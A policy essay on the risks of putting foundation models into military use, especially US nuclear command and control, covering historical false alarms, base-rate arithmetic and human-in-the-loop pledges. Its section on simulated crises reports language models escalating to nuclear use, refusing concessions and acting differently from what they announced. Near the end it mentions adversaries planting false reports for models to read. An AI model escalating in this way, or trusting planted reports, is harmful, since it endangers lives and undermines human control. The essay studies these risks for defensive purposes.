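Several changes in the current policy are justified without an emergency, such as sharing security evidence between services and removing duplicate forms. Staff can also try new models at any time on office work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. A 30-day target is reasonable for these uses even in peacetime.

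An emergency can justify using a model before testers have finished, accepting a known fault, or replacing a long test with a short one for the most dangerous errors. Each of these is acceptable only for the job and the period in which delay would do more harm than the shortcut. An emergency does not justify a permanent deadline for every use, an unpublished waiver with no end date, or cuts to the staff who would have to spot a bad result. A long rivalry with China may justify spending more on quick evaluation, but it applies equally to every model and task, so it can't by itself establish the specific need that a shortcut requires.

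Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis breaks out and a command starts intercepting 20,000 messages a day in a language that few of its staff know. Its linguists can read 2,000. A model could rank the messages by urgency, and the linguists would read the top 1,800 plus 200 that they picked at random from the rest. The need is specific, and without the model the linguists would have to choose by keyword or chance. The service's acquisition executive would accept the risk in writing, and the linguists' commander would sign to agree. Nobody would be allowed to use the rankings to choose targets. The permission would end after 90 days unless both officials signed again.

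The command could start within days, well ahead of the 30-day rule. After 15 days, the linguists would have read 3,000 of the messages that the model ranked low. If none was urgent, the command could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 low-ranked messages were urgent. With about 18,000 messages going unread each day, the linguists could still miss up to 18 urgent ones daily. The commander would know that number when deciding whether to continue.

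## Do these replies hold for nuclear command and control?

A commander can choose to accept 18 missed messages a day, but nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) allows far less room for error because one mistake could kill millions of people. NC3 is the network of people, sensors, links and procedures that a country uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Both replies still hold for some of its routine jobs, such as planning repairs, but they are much weaker where a model would come between the sensors and the people who decide whether a warning is real.

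### Where could a foundation model enter?

US early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how those systems process, verify and present information. Air Force and Space Force officials also want AI to speed up decisions, deliver orders quickly and securely, and help with intelligence, maintenance and logistics, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. They insist that people stay "in the loop", meaning nothing happens until a person acts, or at least "on the loop", meaning a person watches and can step in.

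These uses differ greatly in what an error could do:

| Use | Possible result of a serious error | Time to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | A radio or a spare part is missing when crews need it | Usually days or weeks |
| Carrying messages | An order or a warning arrives late, altered or not at all | Seconds to minutes |
| War planning | A false assumption shapes the options a president sees in a crisis | Months beforehand, minutes during the crisis |
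| Summarizing warning data | A false attack looks real, or a real one looks false | Minutes |
| Advising on or ordering a launch | Nuclear war | None after launch |

The comparative-risk reply may well hold for maintenance, because evaluators can use the military's repair records to compare how often staff and a model fail to predict a breakdown, and inspectors can check the model's advice. But a model that gave the same bad advice about every radio could disable many at once. A language model is an odd choice for sending messages, because an order must arrive exactly as written. Cryptographic software can confirm that it has, and engineers can test that software far more thoroughly than a language model.

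### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

For nuclear command and control, answering "Compared to what?" begins with the record of the existing warning system. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained to the Senate how the system worked. Satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor, and radars then tracked the missile. Because the two sensor types rely on different physical effects, something that fools one is less likely to fool the other. Four command posts compared the results: one at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, one at the Strategic Air Command, and the Pentagon's military command center and its backup.

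Officers discussed anything unusual in a series of conference calls, each with more senior people than the last. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held:

| Conference | Number |
|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference, with more senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack conference, with the president | 0 |

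None of the four threat assessment conferences resulted from an actual attack. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon registered a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and one of them produced an unusual track. Errors in the warning system caused the other two conferences.

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's computers indicated a mass attack. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The warning reached President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to call the president when he learned it was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so officers were skeptical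 from the start, and the radar sites reported no missiles.

At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD's staff saw nothing. The screens cleared, then showed land-based Soviet missiles, and then the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

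The cause was a single failed circuit. NORAD constantly sent the other posts test messages with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles, and the circuit was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Engineers changed a program so it would recognize the fault. When the fault returned on June 6, the changed program did not immediately identify it, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter.

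The best-known Soviet case came on September 26, 1983, when satellites signaled an attack by several American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false (UPI, 2019). He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more missiles.

These cases support the comparative-risk reply, because they show that the old system was not properly assured. A person loaded the tape, and the hardware and software were poor. GAO found that the Air Force had accepted NORAD's computer system in September 1979 even though it was deficient, and several significant warning failures followed. In 1985 GAO reported that the false events still had not stopped.

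### What would a model take away?

People caught all of these errors, so the comparison has to include the ways in which they did it. Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that the command posts had dismissed the data of June 3 within minutes because of three clues:

- The sensors had detected nothing.
- The numbers on the screens did not follow the sequence expected in a real attack.
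- Different command posts were seeing different numbers.

The failed circuit was in a device that turned NORAD's analysis into messages for the other posts. A language model that summarized warning data would do a similar job at about the same point in the chain, but its errors would probably look very different. A model that mistook an exercise for an attack could describe the attack fluently and plausibly. If every post received that description, staff would see no senseless pattern of 2s and no conflicting numbers to show that something was wrong. They could catch the error only by checking the raw sensor data, if they could still see it and had time to look.

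The 1979 training tape shows how dangerous a coherent false alarm is. The tape simulated a believable attack, so independent data from the radar sites mattered much more than it did in the false alarm of June 1980.

A model could also help to expose a false alarm. It might detect that the "attack" matched a recent exercise, and it could apply Petrov's argument that nobody starts a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. But it can help this way only if it works alongside the existing checks. NORAD's repairs in 1980 followed the same principle. Engineers gave its staff a display of what they were sending to the other posts, which they previously could not see. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data, under most conditions, with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

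### How often would an alarm be true?

Because nuclear attacks are so rare, even a very accurate warning program would produce mostly false alarms. Nobody knows what share of suspicious events are real attacks, but suppose for illustration that it is one in a million. Suppose also that the program detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000.

Among 100 million events there would be 100 attacks, and the program would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 100,100 alarms would be true, or about 0.1%. The general formula is:

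P(attack | alarm) = d × p / [d × p + f × (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance that an event is an attack, d is the detection rate, and f is the false-alarm rate. With d at 99%, the formula gives:

| Chance that an event is an attack | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
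| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

Better software is worth having, because a false-alarm rate 100 times lower makes each alarm far more informative. Even then, about 10 in 11 alarms would be false in ordinary times. Evaluators would also need to test the software on about 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm to show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. They might find that many in years of stored satellite data, which would be suitable for testing a specialized program that classifies heat signals. But they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to test detection on.

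The lower half of the table shows why the calm of November 1979 mattered. If the tape had run during a crisis, officers could reasonably have given the same warning much more weight. This is a particular danger if one model summarizes both the political intelligence and the warning data, because a single error could make an attack seem more likely beforehand and also make the alarm look real. Officers might then take these for two separate pieces of evidence.

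An alarm is much more likely to be true when two independent sensors agree. If a satellite and a radar each raise a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, independently, both do so on one in a million. If each also detects 99% of attacks, a joint alarm is true about 49% of the time, even if only one event in a million is an attack. Suppose, though, that officers see both sensors only through one model, which wrongly shows a joint detection once in 10,000 events. The chance that a joint alarm is true then falls to about 1%. The model raises false alarms only a tenth as often as either sensor, but it is a common cause of failure for both, which removes most of the benefit of having two.

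### A baseline nobody can measure

Defenders of AI might answer that people err more often than once in 10,000 cases. They could be right, but the record is too short to tell. Staff handled 147 possible threats in those 18 months without wrongly calling a missile attack conference. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, their true error rate could still have been as high as about 2%.

They could also mistakenly dismiss a real attack, but no real attack has ever tested them. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war and that the system as a whole had worked. But they noticed an air of confusion after staff decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Time reported that Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the president there was "no chance" of irretrievable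 action on ambiguous computer information, which was a stronger claim than the record could support.

The failure that matters most, a nuclear war by mistake, has not happened in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If we treat each year as a trial, then by the 3/n rule this record is consistent with a true risk of up to about 4% a year, though the risk could also be a thousand times lower. A country would have to run a new system for about 3,000 years without such a war to show by experience alone that the system kept the risk below 1 in 1,000 a year.

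The comparative-risk reply therefore can't show that adding a model would leave NC3 as a whole no more dangerous, and critics can't use statistics to show the opposite. The decision whether to add one has to rest on the system's design, especially on how many independent failures it would take for an error to lead to a launch. Sandia's engineers likewise had to rely on design to prevent accidental detonation.

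### Does a shorter warning time require automation?

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made an unusually concrete version of the competitive-necessity reply for nuclear weapons in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI were causing "attack-time compression", shrinking the time in which American leaders could detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct a response that leaders had chosen beforehand. The title refers to Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders.

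Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described this as giving AI control of the launch button. That is a little unfair, since people would choose the responses in advance. But the system would still have to judge whether an attack was real, and the false alarms arose at that step. Lowther and McGiffin wrote three years before ChatGPT, so their proposal was not specifically for a language model.

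The shortage of time for nuclear decisions is a serious and old problem. Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of a land-based Soviet missile at about 30 minutes, and warned that missiles from submarines could arrive sooner and destroy many of the sensors and command posts. But automating the assessment of a warning is only one way to gain time. Suppose an attack arrives ten minutes after detection, and staff need four minutes to assess the warning and three to transmit an order. The president has three minutes to decide. Better communications that cut transmission to one minute would give the president five. A model that cut the assessment to one minute would give the president six, but staff would lose three minutes in which they could call the radar sites.

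A country can also reduce the need for a quick decision. American missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a president could wait for proof of an attack and still retaliate, if someone with authority survived and could reach the crews. More secure command posts and communications would make both more likely. AI that could track submarines would weaken this argument, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that such tracking could be destabilizing. The direct remedy would be to hide the submarines better, because a faster launch system would not make a warning more reliable.

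Another argument for automation is that it could strengthen deterrence. An enemy may doubt that a president would really order a nuclear strike, but an automated system would not need that order. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If so, reducing human control creates both the advantage and the danger. In an invented example, automation halves the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 but adds a 2 in 1,000 chance of a launch by mistake, so the total risk rises to 3 in 1,000. Nobody can measure either of the real probabilities well enough to know whether the trade is a good one.

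"China will not wait" is an even weaker reply for nuclear command and control. The race model assumes that one failure ruins everyone, which fits a mistaken nuclear launch fairly well, so each country has a selfish reason to want the other's warning system to work. If China put an unreliable model into its warning system, Americans would be in more danger, and the United States would add a second source of danger by doing the same.

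### What do the people in charge of the weapons want?

The officers who run US nuclear forces have not asked for a system that would retaliate automatically. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI and data analysis would "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". He also stressed the need for "a human decision in the loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said in August 2026 that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its operational decisions, GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports. An enemy who can plant false reports where a model will read them threatens that integrity.

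Published accounts differ on the hypothetical missile attack that Emil Michael raised in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a defense official says Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes hypersonic missiles and dates the exchange to early December 2025. According to The Republic, Michael later described a Chinese missile and 90 seconds to respond. Anthropic said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defense.

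All three versions concern shooting missiles down, not launching nuclear weapons. Firing interceptors at a false target wastes them and may alarm a rival, which is far less serious than starting a nuclear war by retaliating against a false attack. A 90-second limit on the decision to intercept therefore doesn't justify the same limit on the decision to retaliate. Missile defense and nuclear command may share warning data, however, so engineers would have to make sure that an automatic interception did not itself count as evidence of an attack.

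### How have models behaved in simulated crises?

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

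At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2's behavior depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them in every game and won 75%. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war.

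These results don't show that a model would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models, which have since overtaken all three he tested, may behave differently. His rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory and a large enough gain won the game. No people played under the same rules, so the experiment has no human baseline, and people might have escalated too.

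The effect of deadlines is harder to dismiss, although Payne couldn't fully separate it from the effect of the games' different stories. A model's caution in a test with plenty of time may be a poor guide to its advice when only minutes remain, which is the situation NC3 exists to handle. Payne therefore recommends testing models under different time limits.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) includes a human baseline. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis between American and Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine.

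All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the results. This insensitivity would be a serious fault in a model that helps a president guess how a particular foreign leader will react.

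This study tested models that are now very old, in a crisis that offered no nuclear options. The game had no best answer, so a difference from the experts is not necessarily an error. The models' task was also to imitate teams of people, not to give the best advice. Together, the two studies give good reason to test a model before it advises anyone in a nuclear crisis, but neither shows whether today's models would do better or worse than human advisers.

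### What has the United States promised?

In February 2026 a senior defense official told The Washington Post that department policy still requires "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons" and that no policy under consideration would hand this decision to AI. The story, as carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, lists the United States, Britain, France and China, but not Russia, as having made similar pledges. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle in November 2024 (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

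Congress wrote a related principle into the defense authorization act for 2025. The provision states as US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It sets no penalty for violating that policy.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised human involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use, but the official's statement in February mentioned only decisions on whether to use the weapons. A president who ordered a strike because of a model's false summary would still satisfy the February wording. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, told the Post that the real question is how far AI will affect the human decision.

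The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Existing nuclear practice offers some models. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) groups nuclear safeguards into three types: checks that an order is genuine, limits on how much of the force one compromised part can reach, and checks on the order itself, such as requiring more than one person to approve it. Torges notes that commanders have good reason to adopt the first two, which protect their control, but often resist the third because it constrains them.

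A comparable safeguard for warning data would require sensor readings to reach at least two command posts without passing through a model, and would forbid any change in alert level based on a model's summary alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends that every nuclear-armed country conduct new safety reviews that account for AI.

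Such a review could include an experiment. In some exercises, organizers would feed the crews a false attack as coherent as the one on the 1979 tape, and in others a simulation of a real attack. Half the crews would have the model's summaries and half would not. The organizers would record how many crews in each group correctly identified each kind of attack and how long they took. Crews who know they are in an exercise may not behave as they would during a real alert, but the results would at least show whether the model made a false alarm harder to recognize.
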